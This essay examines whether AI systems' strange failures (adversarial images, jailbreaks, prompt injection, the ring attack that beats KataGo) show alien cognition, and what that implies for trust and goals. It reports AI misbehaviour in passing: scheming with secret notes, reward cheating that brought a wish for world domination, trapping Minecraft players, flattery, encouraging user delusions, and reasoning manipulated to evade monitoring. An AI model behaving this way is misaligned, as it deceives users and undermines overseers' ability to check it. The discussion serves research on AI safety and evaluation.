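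A model can score poorly at predicting people without making strange mistakes, because it may avoid a mistake that people commonly make. Later training also doesn't always make models less like people. Hou and colleagues cite research in which it strengthened human-like biases in decisions.

Training can also make a model more like people. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model that researchers had trained further on human choices from some of these experiments. After that training, it predicted people better by 0.28 standard deviations, even on tasks the training had not included. This counts against premise 4, at least for the kinds of choice in these experiments. If developers can make the same network more or less like people by changing what they reward, the difference between the network and people partly results from the developers' aims.

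### Predicting a model's next mistake

People often use one answer to judge whether to trust the next. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), volunteers estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, and could revise their estimate after seeing whether it had answered a different question correctly. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks.

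For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their minds. When they did, they often reasoned as they would about a person, for example by treating a mistake on an easy question as a bad sign for a hard one. That reasoning could mislead them. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, for example, worked out an economic quantity correctly but got basic arithmetic wrong.

To test whether this problem was specific to models, Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller comparison using chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Volunteers predicted other people's answers more accurately than models' answers. People were right more often when volunteers were more confident in them, but this relationship was less clear for models. This supports Schneier and Sanders's point about clustering, though the human answers came from only 15 people. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*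 (2024), Rambachan attributes the result to models lacking people's patterns of expertise, and adds that people may get better at predicting models with practice.

The study's best-known finding is that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is a person's belief that the answer will be right, each prediction earns

$$y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

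The researchers then rescale the total to between 0 and 1. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to doubting wrong answers. GPT-4 had the highest score of eight models (0.569) with $\alpha = 1$, but the lowest (0.379) with $\alpha = 99$, which represents someone who would use a model only if at least 99% sure it would answer correctly.

But the highest score in that case was only 0.392. At such a large $\alpha$, the score depends almost entirely on people's doubts about wrong answers, so these figures imply that people would have been a little over 60% confident in the wrong answers of either model. The beliefs were also estimates from a program trained on the survey. The finding is that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's wrong answers than the other model's, although GPT-4 gave fewer of them.

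Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, find that people judge AI by what is easy or difficult for humans. People lower their opinion of a model sharply when it fails a task humans find easy, even though it may still perform well overall, so they may reject a useful system.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected mistakes on easy tasks to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. They showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and got one, three or five out of ten wrong. Some people saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded.

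The average bid fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after mistakes on easy diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool whose abilities differ from a person's if they can learn what it is good at, as they do with calculators. Both patterns of mistakes in the experiment were easy to learn because they depended on how complex the diagram was. The experiment didn't include mistakes without a pattern, the kind that Schneier and Sanders say language models make.

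## Whether unlike failures show an unlike kind of intelligence

Premise 1 holds for many attacks, because models fail on inputs that give people no trouble. But these failures may not reveal much about how models work. A failure can mislead if testers found it under conditions that no person has ever faced, or if it comes from something other than the ability they meant to test.

### The clerk who could be copied

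An attacker may be able to read a model's weights, try thousands of variations and start over after every refusal. We can see how much these advantages matter by imagining them used against a person. In this example, a machine can make exact copies of a bank clerk as she was at 9 a.m. one Monday. A swindler tells the first copy a story and asks for an unauthorised transfer. She refuses, so the machine makes another copy, who has never met him, and he tries again with one detail changed.

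Suppose one story in 5,000 would work on her. If he picks stories at random, his chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{5{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.86$$

He can do better by keeping any change that makes a copy of the clerk hesitate, then returning to that moment to try different next sentences. If he also had a brain scanner that showed which words brought her closer to agreeing, he could work much as a computed attack does. He might end up with a story that mentions a boat, breaks off for eleven seconds and misquotes a hymn. Someone who read only the transcript might think the clerk had a very strange mind, though her colleagues had never noticed anything odd about her.

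Nobody can run this experiment. Gaziv and colleagues came fairly close by using a robust network to find ways to alter pictures, then showing the altered pictures to people, but those people may have been describing the altered pictures correctly.

A failure is evidence that a system processes information in an alien way only if an alien system would be more likely to fail than a human-like one. If $F$ means that testers find a failure that looks absurd to people, the odds change as follows:

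$$\frac{P(\text{alien}\mid F)}{P(\text{human-like}\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid\text{alien})}{P(F\mid\text{human-like})}\times\frac{P(\text{alien})}{P(\text{human-like})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the failure favours "alien". The probabilities in this table are illustrative, and the last row assumes that the two possibilities were equally likely to begin with.

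| | Ordinary test | Unlimited search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an alien system fails | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance that a human-like system fails | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood ratio | 19 | about 1.6 |
| Probability of "alien" after a failure | 95% | 61% |

A failure found in an ordinary test is strong evidence, but the same failure is weak evidence if finding it took an unlimited search. On these numbers, an unlimited search that found nothing would be more informative than one that succeeded, because it would favour "human-like" by 8 to 1 (0.40 to 0.05).

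Five independent failures, each with a ratio of about 1.6, would together favour "alien" by about 10 to 1. But red teamers often find many versions of one weakness, and these add much less evidence than five separate weaknesses would.

The figure of 0.60 can't be right for every kind of failure. It seems reasonable for a long conversation that ends in a bad decision, since con artists can talk people into bad decisions in a single attempt. It seems far too high for a string of nonsense that makes the listener recite a particular sentence about a street in Minneapolis. If the crocodile conjecture is true, no search would find a 1% change in colour that makes a person see bananas as a crocodile. A model's failure on such a picture would then be strong evidence that it differs from people, however long the attacker had searched.

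Many attacks work on models the attacker never searched for weaknesses, which is a good reply to the objection about unequal conditions. Buckner recounts that this surprised researchers, who had expected each adversarial image to exploit the quirks of one network. Some prompt injections in Gray Swan's competition also carried over from one model to others.

The story about the boat and the hymn might work only on copies of the clerk. If it also worked on the first try on clerks all over the country, it would have to exploit something clerks have in common, and the swindler's 10,000 attempts on one clerk would no longer explain his success with the rest. Likewise, when an attack transfers from one model to others, the weakness isn't peculiar to the first model. But transfer doesn't show that people lack the weakness. Someone would have to try the attack on people to find that out.

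### When a failure hides an ability

A system can also have an ability and still fail a test of it. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure on a task always means it lacks the ability the task is meant to test.

A model can fail a test just because of how testers ask the question. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, testers can ask it which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because commenting on grammar is a different skill from following it.

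People may also get more preparation than models. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no examples. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Some failures disappear when a model does more computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can refine its internal state many times before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of refinement the model favoured "jars", but after more rounds, with the same weights, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

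One process inside a network can also interfere with another. Researchers studied this in small networks that do clock arithmetic, like the one that used trigonometry. During training, such a network can learn a general method for these sums while it still has memorised answers to particular ones. The memorised answers lower its score on new sums until later training removes them.

Linguists make similar allowances for people, and don't conclude that someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" doesn't know English. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether it is fair to overlook such slips in people but count them against models. Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the general habit of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Researchers could correct for it by excusing some of models' mistakes or counting more of people's.

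People could use this defence to excuse any failure, so Millière and Rathkopf require an auxiliary factor to make performance worse and to be conceptually separate from the ability in question. People can still disagree about which factors are separate. Language models do well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but they do worse when the alphabet is in a new order. Defenders of the models attribute the drop to the counting that the reordered version requires, and Millière and Rathkopf agree that counting is a separate demand. A sceptic could reply that someone who understands "the next letter" should be able to apply it to any alphabet.

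Firestone points out that allowing for such limits can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to speak, but this might be because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who grew up in a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it much harder to attribute chimpanzees' trouble with language to their vocal tracts.

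Firestone's example for machines is a test in which networks had to decide whether two abstract shapes were the same or different. Nine image networks scored at or near chance on the task, which people find trivial. The networks had the same two answers to choose from as people, and the researchers had ruled out sharpness of vision as the cause. They described a fundamental inability in networks that process an image in one direction, without feedback. But even this conclusion may have been too broad, because Funke and colleagues later argued that feedback may not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks.

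These conditions help sort the failures in earlier sections. The model that gave the wrong answer about "fortawesome" had the right information, but an unfamiliar token kept it from using that information. The panda misclassification is harder to excuse, because recognising a panda mostly consists of weighing visual evidence, and a network in which faint noise outweighs a whole panda is doing the task itself badly.

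Even a real difference in procedure doesn't necessarily count against a system's intelligence. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a system lacks a genuine ability if its method is unlike ours. If a model has learned a way to add any two numbers, it can add, whether or not people do it that way. They judge a method by how general and flexible it is.

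### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

Strange failures are hardest to explain away in the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses the network to look ahead.

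In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position, but it could not read the weights. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which lost KataGo the game only because of how the computer rules count points. The researchers blocked that strategy and trained a second version.

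The second attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attacker otherwise plays poorly, and even amateurs beat it.

The usual excuses don't fit KataGo's losses to the attacker well. Firestone suggests that unequal conditions may explain some strange-looking play in video games, since a machine may see the whole map at once and react faster than any person. In Go, both players see the same board and take turns. A shortage of computation doesn't explain the losses either. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best people, the attacker won 97.3% of games. With 10 million positions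 per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72%. Judging whether a group of stones is safe is also a central part of Go, so the failure can't be blamed on a demand separate from the game.

The attacker had the advantage of playing an opponent that couldn't learn from its losses. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from records of the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help against a KataGo program that someone else was running online. The expert won more than 90% of the games, and could win even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy. The attacking program also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman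 programs, without any further training. Those rates are low, but the attacking program loses to amateurs, so it wouldn't be expected to beat a superhuman program at all.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the improved versions and tried two defences of their own. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a winning strategy and KataGo then trained against it. They also built a new program around a vision transformer, a kind of self-attention network, in case the fault lay in KataGo's convolutional design. They trained new attackers against each program:

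| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 512 | 81% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attackers used some form of the ring, with differences in details such as the shape of the stones inside it, which barely affect how hard the position is for a person. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every attacker from those rounds, but not a new one trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best programs fail to represent a kind of shape that amateurs learn easily.

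This is good evidence for premises 2 and 3. The failure revealed something about how KataGo judges groups of stones that years of use by professionals had not. Wang and colleagues also found a trace of the failure inside the network when they compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The network's activity was fairly similar up to a certain layer and then differed sharply in a few places. Training against the attack changed activity in those same places.

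Premise 4 gets less support. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that plays only opponents with its own habits may never have to learn about rings. A person who had only played against copies of themselves might have blind spots too. The defences also made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might remove the weakness altogether, though nobody has done it.

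KataGo is also a special case because it learned from its own games. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so their blind spots may be more like ours.

### Real patterns and lens flare

Calling these responses failures assumes that the network is wrong. Buckner asks whether the network has found real patterns that people miss or artefacts like lens flare, and the answer determines whether it is wrong.

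An artefact is a systematic effect of how something is observed or processed, not a property of the thing itself. While living in Germany, Buckner often cycled through a forest where sunlight flickering between the trees would set off a visual migraine, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of view. This happened nowhere else in the country, so seeing the shape there always meant being in the forest, even though it came from Buckner's brain and was not a feature of the trees. A network's processing might similarly produce a signal that reliably accompanies pandas without being part of what a panda looks like.

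Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds will be blue after that date. Everyone expects them to be green, and Goodman wanted to know what justifies this. The best reason he could find was that "green" is entrenched in the way we already talk and reason. The philosopher Quine added that evolution had shaped people to notice the properties that helped their ancestors survive.

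Networks don't have that history. In the training photographs, a cat's shape and a faint pattern in the pixels may both predict "cat", just as "green" and "grue" both fit the emeralds. An adversarial example is like the arrival of the date, because the shape and the pattern now predict different labels. People go by the shape. The earlier photographs don't prove them right, but anyone who wants to know which animal was in front of the camera has an obvious reason to agree with them.

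Buckner thinks we should hesitate before dismissing such patterns. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, beat the best models built on principles people could understand. Buckner speculates that networks of this kind succeed by using patterns spread across the whole protein, which may resemble the patterns that make image classifiers easy to fool. If so, the same trait would be behind both AlphaFold's success and the image classifiers' errors.

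If only one of several methods finds a pattern in the same data, the pattern is more likely to be an artefact of that method. By this test, the evidence on image classifiers is mixed. The patterns carry over between networks of different designs, which suggests that they are real. But Li and colleagues found that they were of little use to networks trained without labels, which suggests that they partly reflect one style of training. The Google DeepMind experiments suggest that the patterns are real, because people leaned slightly towards the attack's answer, and a pure artefact of a network's processing shouldn't affect people.

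Another test is to intervene. Migraine medicine would remove the jagged shape but leave the forest unchanged. If biologists could use a network's pattern to make a protein fold differently, they would have strong evidence that the pattern was real.

Whether the patterns are real or artefacts matters more for premise 4 than for premise 3. Either way, the network relies on something that people mostly ignore. If the patterns are real, the network has something like an extra sense, and the difference may last. Artefacts may be easier to remove once researchers know their cause. For example, early image generators left faint checkerboards in their pictures, and researchers traced these to one step in the process and found a replacement for it. But what counts as an artefact also depends on what people want. Lens flares are usually unwanted, but the director J. J. Abrams put them into a *Star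 Trek* film on purpose.

### Similar errors and different errors

Even if different errors show that models work differently from people, few researchers accept that similar errors show they work the same way. The forum post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* argues that there are many ways to reach a wrong answer, so a model that makes human-looking mistakes may just be about as good at the task as a distracted person.

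The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that could hold any conversation by looking up replies that a huge team had written in advance. Its behaviour would match a person's perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains that most philosophers deny that such a machine would be intelligent, because of how it produces its answers.

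The same problem affects Centaur, the language model that researchers trained on human choices. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that Centaur's training rewarded it for matching people's answers, so its success at matching them is little evidence of how it does so. They gave other language models a description of a standard decision task without training them on it, and some matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Centaur is therefore better evidence that training can make a model's answers more human than that it can do the same for the underlying process.

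Different errors prove more than similar errors do, though a sceptic might argue that both prove little. Two systems that follow the same procedure, on the same input and from the same starting state, must give the same answer. If their answers differ, at least one of those things must differ. Matching answers don't prove that the procedures match, because different procedures can give the same result, as Quicksort and Mergesort do when they sort a list of numbers.

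A single failure that people don't share is enough to show that an AI system isn't fully equivalent to a person. But that is a weak conclusion, because people aren't fully equivalent to one another either. Firestone points out that the same insect can frighten one person and fascinate another, and nobody takes this as a sign that their brains are radically different. Even a single language model can answer the same question in two ways when its output is sampled at random.

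Premise 4 requires the much stronger claim that people and models have little in common. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a person and a model do nine of them in the same way. An attacker who searches for inputs they handle differently will keep finding inputs that depend on the tenth step. The attacker's collection would look the same if all ten steps were different.

Suppose two satellite navigation systems find routes by the same method, but one has a map with a bridge missing. A tester who looked for journeys on which they disagreed would find a long list of river crossings. Someone who saw only that list might think the systems had nothing in common.

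Inputs are better evidence about overlap if they weren't chosen because people and models respond to them differently. Tests on systems that weren't used to choose the inputs are also better evidence. In one such test, the 17 robust classifiers agreed with people more often than chance, but less often than people agreed with one another. As with similar errors, this kind of agreement makes shared processing more likely but doesn't prove it.

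The replies to the forum post show how easily people confuse the two claims. One commenter argued that models are not very alien, citing more than a dozen papers that compare language models with recordings of brain activity. The post's author answered that these papers concern the parts of the brain that process language, while the post was about human thought as a whole. Both could be right, since a model could resemble the brain's language system and still have nothing like the rest of the brain.

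Another commenter proposed an experiment to rule out the possibility that models simply pick up human mistakes from their training text. Researchers would train people and a model to predict a new sequence that no human had written, so any errors they shared could not have come from human text. The commenter expected both the people and the model to behave like someone making a snap judgment.

### The network and the character

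A chatbot may be better described as two things, a network and a character it simulates, than as the single "model" discussed so far. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, because the network has to predict what all kinds of people would write. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, someone who talks to a chatbot is talking to something like a character in a story that the network is writing.

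This would let a human-like character run on a network that works nothing like a brain. It also explains why Marks and colleagues recommend thinking about the Assistant in human terms, as a reader might consider the motives of a character in a novel. In an example from Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a model that learned to cheat in training also developed a desire for world domination, apparently because cheating suggested that the Assistant was a malicious character. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating, the desire disappeared. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

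A failure could then come from the network or from the character. When an actor playing Hamlet forgets a line, we attribute the lapse to the actor, not to Hamlet. Similarly, we learn about the network from the confusion over "fortawesome", but very little about the Assistant. The responses to nonsense strings that produce a chosen sentence also seem to come from the network, since it is hard to think of a character who would say that sentence in response to the nonsense but not once someone removed the punctuation.

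Giving in to persuasion looks more like a failure of character. If the Assistant is a polite, cooperative person in a story, we should expect it to be too accommodating towards someone who has already got it to agree to something small. Prompt injection is less clear, because the fault may lie in how the network keeps track of who is speaking. If the Assistant mistakes the words on a web page for its user's instructions, it may be behaving reasonably when it follows them.

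Researchers could test this by giving one network several characters and trying the same attacks on each. Failures that affected every character would probably come from the network, while failures that affected an obliging character but not a suspicious one would be easier to attribute to the character. The two causes won't always be easy to separate, because the character exists only through what the network computes.

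If the distinction between the network and the Assistant holds, premise 3 could be true of the network but misleading about the Assistant. People could still predict most of the Assistant's behaviour in human terms despite a bizarre failure, and a human-looking conversation would be weak evidence that the network works like a brain.

How far the character explains a model's behaviour is still uncertain. The discussion-forum version of *The persona selection model* describes a range of views. At one end, an agent behind the Assistant uses it as a puppet for its own purposes. This view is called the "masked shoggoth", after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the simulation and has no goals of its own. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* guesses that current models are somewhere in between.

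Strange failures are weak evidence for choosing between these views. If a meaningless string makes the Assistant talk about a street in Minneapolis, the character has clearly broken down, but as with a program crash, that can happen without another agent taking over.

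## From unlike mistakes to unlike goals, and to trust

Some people conclude from models' strange failures that a model deserves less trust than a person who behaves the same way, or that models may have goals no person would have. Both conclusions go beyond how the models work. Someone could accept premise 3, that the model works differently from people, and still reject both.

### What passing the bar exam shows

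When someone passes the bar exam, clients assume that the new lawyer can also do many things the exam didn't test, such as noticing that a witness has left something out. They are usually right, because people who can pass the exam tend to have these other abilities too. Some critics of AI argue that a model's pass is weaker evidence of these other abilities, since they may not go together with exam skills in models.

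Suppose 95% of people who pass an exam can also keep track of filing deadlines. That figure describes people, and finding the figure for models would require testing models on filing deadlines. This goes further than Mancoridis and colleagues' point that a model can pass an exam without understanding even the concept the exam is about.

The critics say the same about character. People judge honesty partly by signs that are hard to fake, such as nervousness, and evolution may have made them good at noticing these signs. There is no reason to expect a model to show the same signs. Developers also train models on how people rate the models' answers, which rewards a model for seeming trustworthy whether or not it is. Models that flatter users or hide unwelcome facts probably learned to do so this way.

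In Vafa and colleagues' small comparison, volunteers predicted other people's answers better than models' answers, which supports the argument about abilities. The critics' main evidence, adversarial inputs, is weaker. They take these inputs as a sign that models have alien concepts, but some of the failures may come from how a network stores features or splits up text. The argument about exams assumes only that a model can be good at one thing and bad at another when the two normally go together in people, so it can hold even if models don't have alien concepts.

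The argument shows that we can't assume a model has the untested abilities, but it doesn't show that the model lacks them. Testers can check for them directly and can give a model thousands of practice cases, more than any law firm could give a new recruit.

### Judging a machine by its record

The same critics ask why anyone would apply human standards to a machine. People trust lifts because engineers have tested them and they rarely fall, not because they think lifts have good character. If we judged models in the same way, strange mistakes would matter only as far as they made a model's record worse.

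In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Carlsmith points out that image classifiers can be reliable enough for practical use even though adversarial examples fool them but not people. A program that sorts cat pictures can disagree with people about some possible pictures, as long as it correctly sorts enough of the ones it receives.

A good record has to be long, however. If a system has completed $n$ independent tasks without a serious failure, the highest failure rate $p$ that would still give such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

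$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if a model completes 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, its true rate of serious failures could still be about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a company that ran the model a million times a year might see 1,000 of them.

The calculation also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. This is reasonable for a lift, which does the same job every day, but people keep finding new uses for models, and developers often replace the models themselves. When a lawyer takes on an unfamiliar kind of case, clients assume the lawyer will handle it roughly as other competent lawyers would. The critics reject that kind of assumption about models, so a model's record is reassuring mainly about the tasks the record covers.

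### Pachocki's argument from origins

"An Alien Mind", the September 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is also mainly concerned with behaviour in new situations. Pachocki writes that developers grow AI more than they design it. They repeat a simple optimisation step using enormous computing power, which produces a system whose overall behaviour nobody can fully describe. Because this process differs fundamentally from the one that produced human intelligence, "we cannot assume it [AI] adheres to human principles by default". Nor can we assume that a model will extend those principles to new cases as a person would.

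Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which means trying to do what someone has asked, from value alignment, which means acting on good principles even when the instructions are unclear or the situation is new. An AI office assistant told to cut costs shows goal alignment by looking for savings, and value alignment by keeping the fire alarms even though nobody mentioned them.

Developers have two main ways of training for this, and Pachocki describes weaknesses in both. They can reward good behaviour while the model learns to complete tasks, but that behaviour may not carry over to situations not covered in training. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Developers can also build on the good characters in a model's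 training text, as the persona selection model suggests. But further training on very hard goals can then teach the model to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

This argument depends little on attacks. Pachocki mentions adversarial situations in passing, as one kind in which a model should still act reasonably. If every jailbreak stopped working, models would still come from the same process, and the argument would be just as strong.

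But the argument is only a reason not to assume that models generalise as people do. A different process can still produce a similar result, especially if it learns from human writing. Carlsmith thinks that learning from human writing makes concepts such as honesty more likely to shape a model's motives, because the model learns them early in training. But the model could also understand honesty and not care about it. The Hugging Face incident doesn't settle the question either, since people also follow the letter of one rule while ignoring the spirit of the others.

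The obvious response is to check how models generalise. OpenAI's main method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

### Strange behaviour as a sign of strange drives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use strange behaviour as evidence about goals. In an online supplement to the book, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they compare two imaginary AIs. One deeply wants to be helpful, while the other has stranger drives that lead it to help under ordinary conditions but would make it behave differently if conditions changed. The two would behave the same way most of the time, so Yudkowsky and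 Soares look at unusual cases.

Their examples include an early version of Claude Opus 4 that schemed and left itself secret notes, and a Claude model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. They also cite jailbreaks, which they take as a sign that weird behavior is never hard to bring out. They draw an analogy with evolution, which in effect trained people to pass on their genes. Prehistoric people did this well, but once people invented contraception, it became clear that they had wanted something else.

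Yudkowsky and Soares put particular weight on conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged users' delusions. Language models recognise that such behaviour is harmful when asked about it in the abstract, but ChatGPT did it anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that knowing what is friendly doesn't ensure friendly behaviour, though they acknowledge that they can only speculate about the cause. ChatGPT might have been pursuing some peculiar kind of user satisfaction, or it might have lost access to what it knew after six hours of conversation. If the second explanation is right, the behaviour would reflect another gap between competence and performance, not a foreign goal.

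In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that the bad behaviour in the supplement's main list is human. A chatbot that praises Hitler, for example, is copying something people have done. The three founded Mechanize to automate all valuable work, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their argument is still convincing for blackmail and antisemitism, which models could easily have picked up from human writing, but less so for the Minecraft players, who were not on that list. Carlsmith similarly finds that when models have sought power or deceived people, they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task.

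Barnett and colleagues also dismiss the evidence from jailbreaks, because they see no reason to expect a superintelligent AI's environment to select inputs that make it fail. That seems too optimistic, since attackers already plant instructions in the emails and web pages that agents read. A better reason to doubt this evidence is that a jailbreak shows a model's refusal training has failed, but reveals little about what the model would pursue if nobody were attacking it.

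Others object that the examples matter little to Yudkowsky and Soares's case. The two would probably be just as worried if no model had ever schemed or trapped anyone in a box, because their main argument is about training. Many different goals could produce the behaviour developers reward, so good behaviour in training doesn't show which goal a model has. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call language models "noisy sources of evidence" and warn against assuming that lessons from these models will apply to superintelligence.

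If finding strange behaviour makes a theory more likely, then not finding it would have to make the theory less likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that models have alien drives, and a 75% chance that strange incidents will turn up. If an incident would raise the 50% to 60%, its absence would have to lower it to 20%, because the two possibilities must average out to the original figure:

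$$0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.50$$

Someone who would have stayed at 50% without any incidents can't treat the incidents as evidence, though they may still be useful illustrations. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often count models' bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations but not their good behaviour.

This objection does not affect the main argument about training, so even people who agreed about the Minecraft players could still disagree about superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues dispute the training argument separately, arguing that evolution could shape people's motives only through their genes, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network directly.

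### Errors with and without a direction

A guest who knocks over several glasses at a party is probably just clumsy. If every glass belonged to the host, and the guest crossed the room to reach the last one, people would suspect a motive. Similarly, a model's errors are better evidence of a goal if they keep leading to the same result.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

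$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by error the "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all the error comes from scatter.

For a multiple-choice question, each answer can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Suppose the correct answer is A, or (1, 0, 0, 0). A model answers ten times, choosing A four times and B, C and D twice each. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so

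$$\text{Bias}^2 = 0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.48$$

Each wrong answer is at a squared distance of 2 from the correct one, and six of the ten are wrong, so the average error is 1.2. The variance is the remaining 0.72, or 60% of the error. Other sets of ten answers give different results:

| Ten answers (A is correct) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
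| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tried this version of the measure and two others, and found similar patterns with all three.

The last row shows that the name "incoherence" can mislead. A model that is usually right but occasionally chooses B scores 90%, even if it makes no other mistake. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the study switches between this technical meaning and the ordinary one. A forum post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

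### Difficulty, reasoning length and model size

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks that a model spent longer on.

Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared a model's attempts at the same task. They separated the attempts that took more reasoning or actions than usual from the rest. The longer attempts succeeded about as often but were much less consistent with one another, so difficulty alone can't explain the pattern.

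A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so more reasoning does not necessarily make a model erratic. A model may reason for longer when it has already gone wrong, in which case the length would be a symptom of the problem.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds, but the effect of size on consistency was mixed. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so the remaining errors were slightly less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The study assumed that the answer key had no mistakes, but any it did have could explain part of the result for easy questions. A strong model that kept giving the right answer to a question with a wrong key would be counted as making a consistent error.

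In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their aim at the right point improved faster than their reliability in moving towards it. This is the opposite of what people fear from a competent AI with the wrong goal. But a network that copies a program's steps is very different from a chatbot, and RobertM argues that the experiments can't support conclusions about how hard it will be to align future systems.

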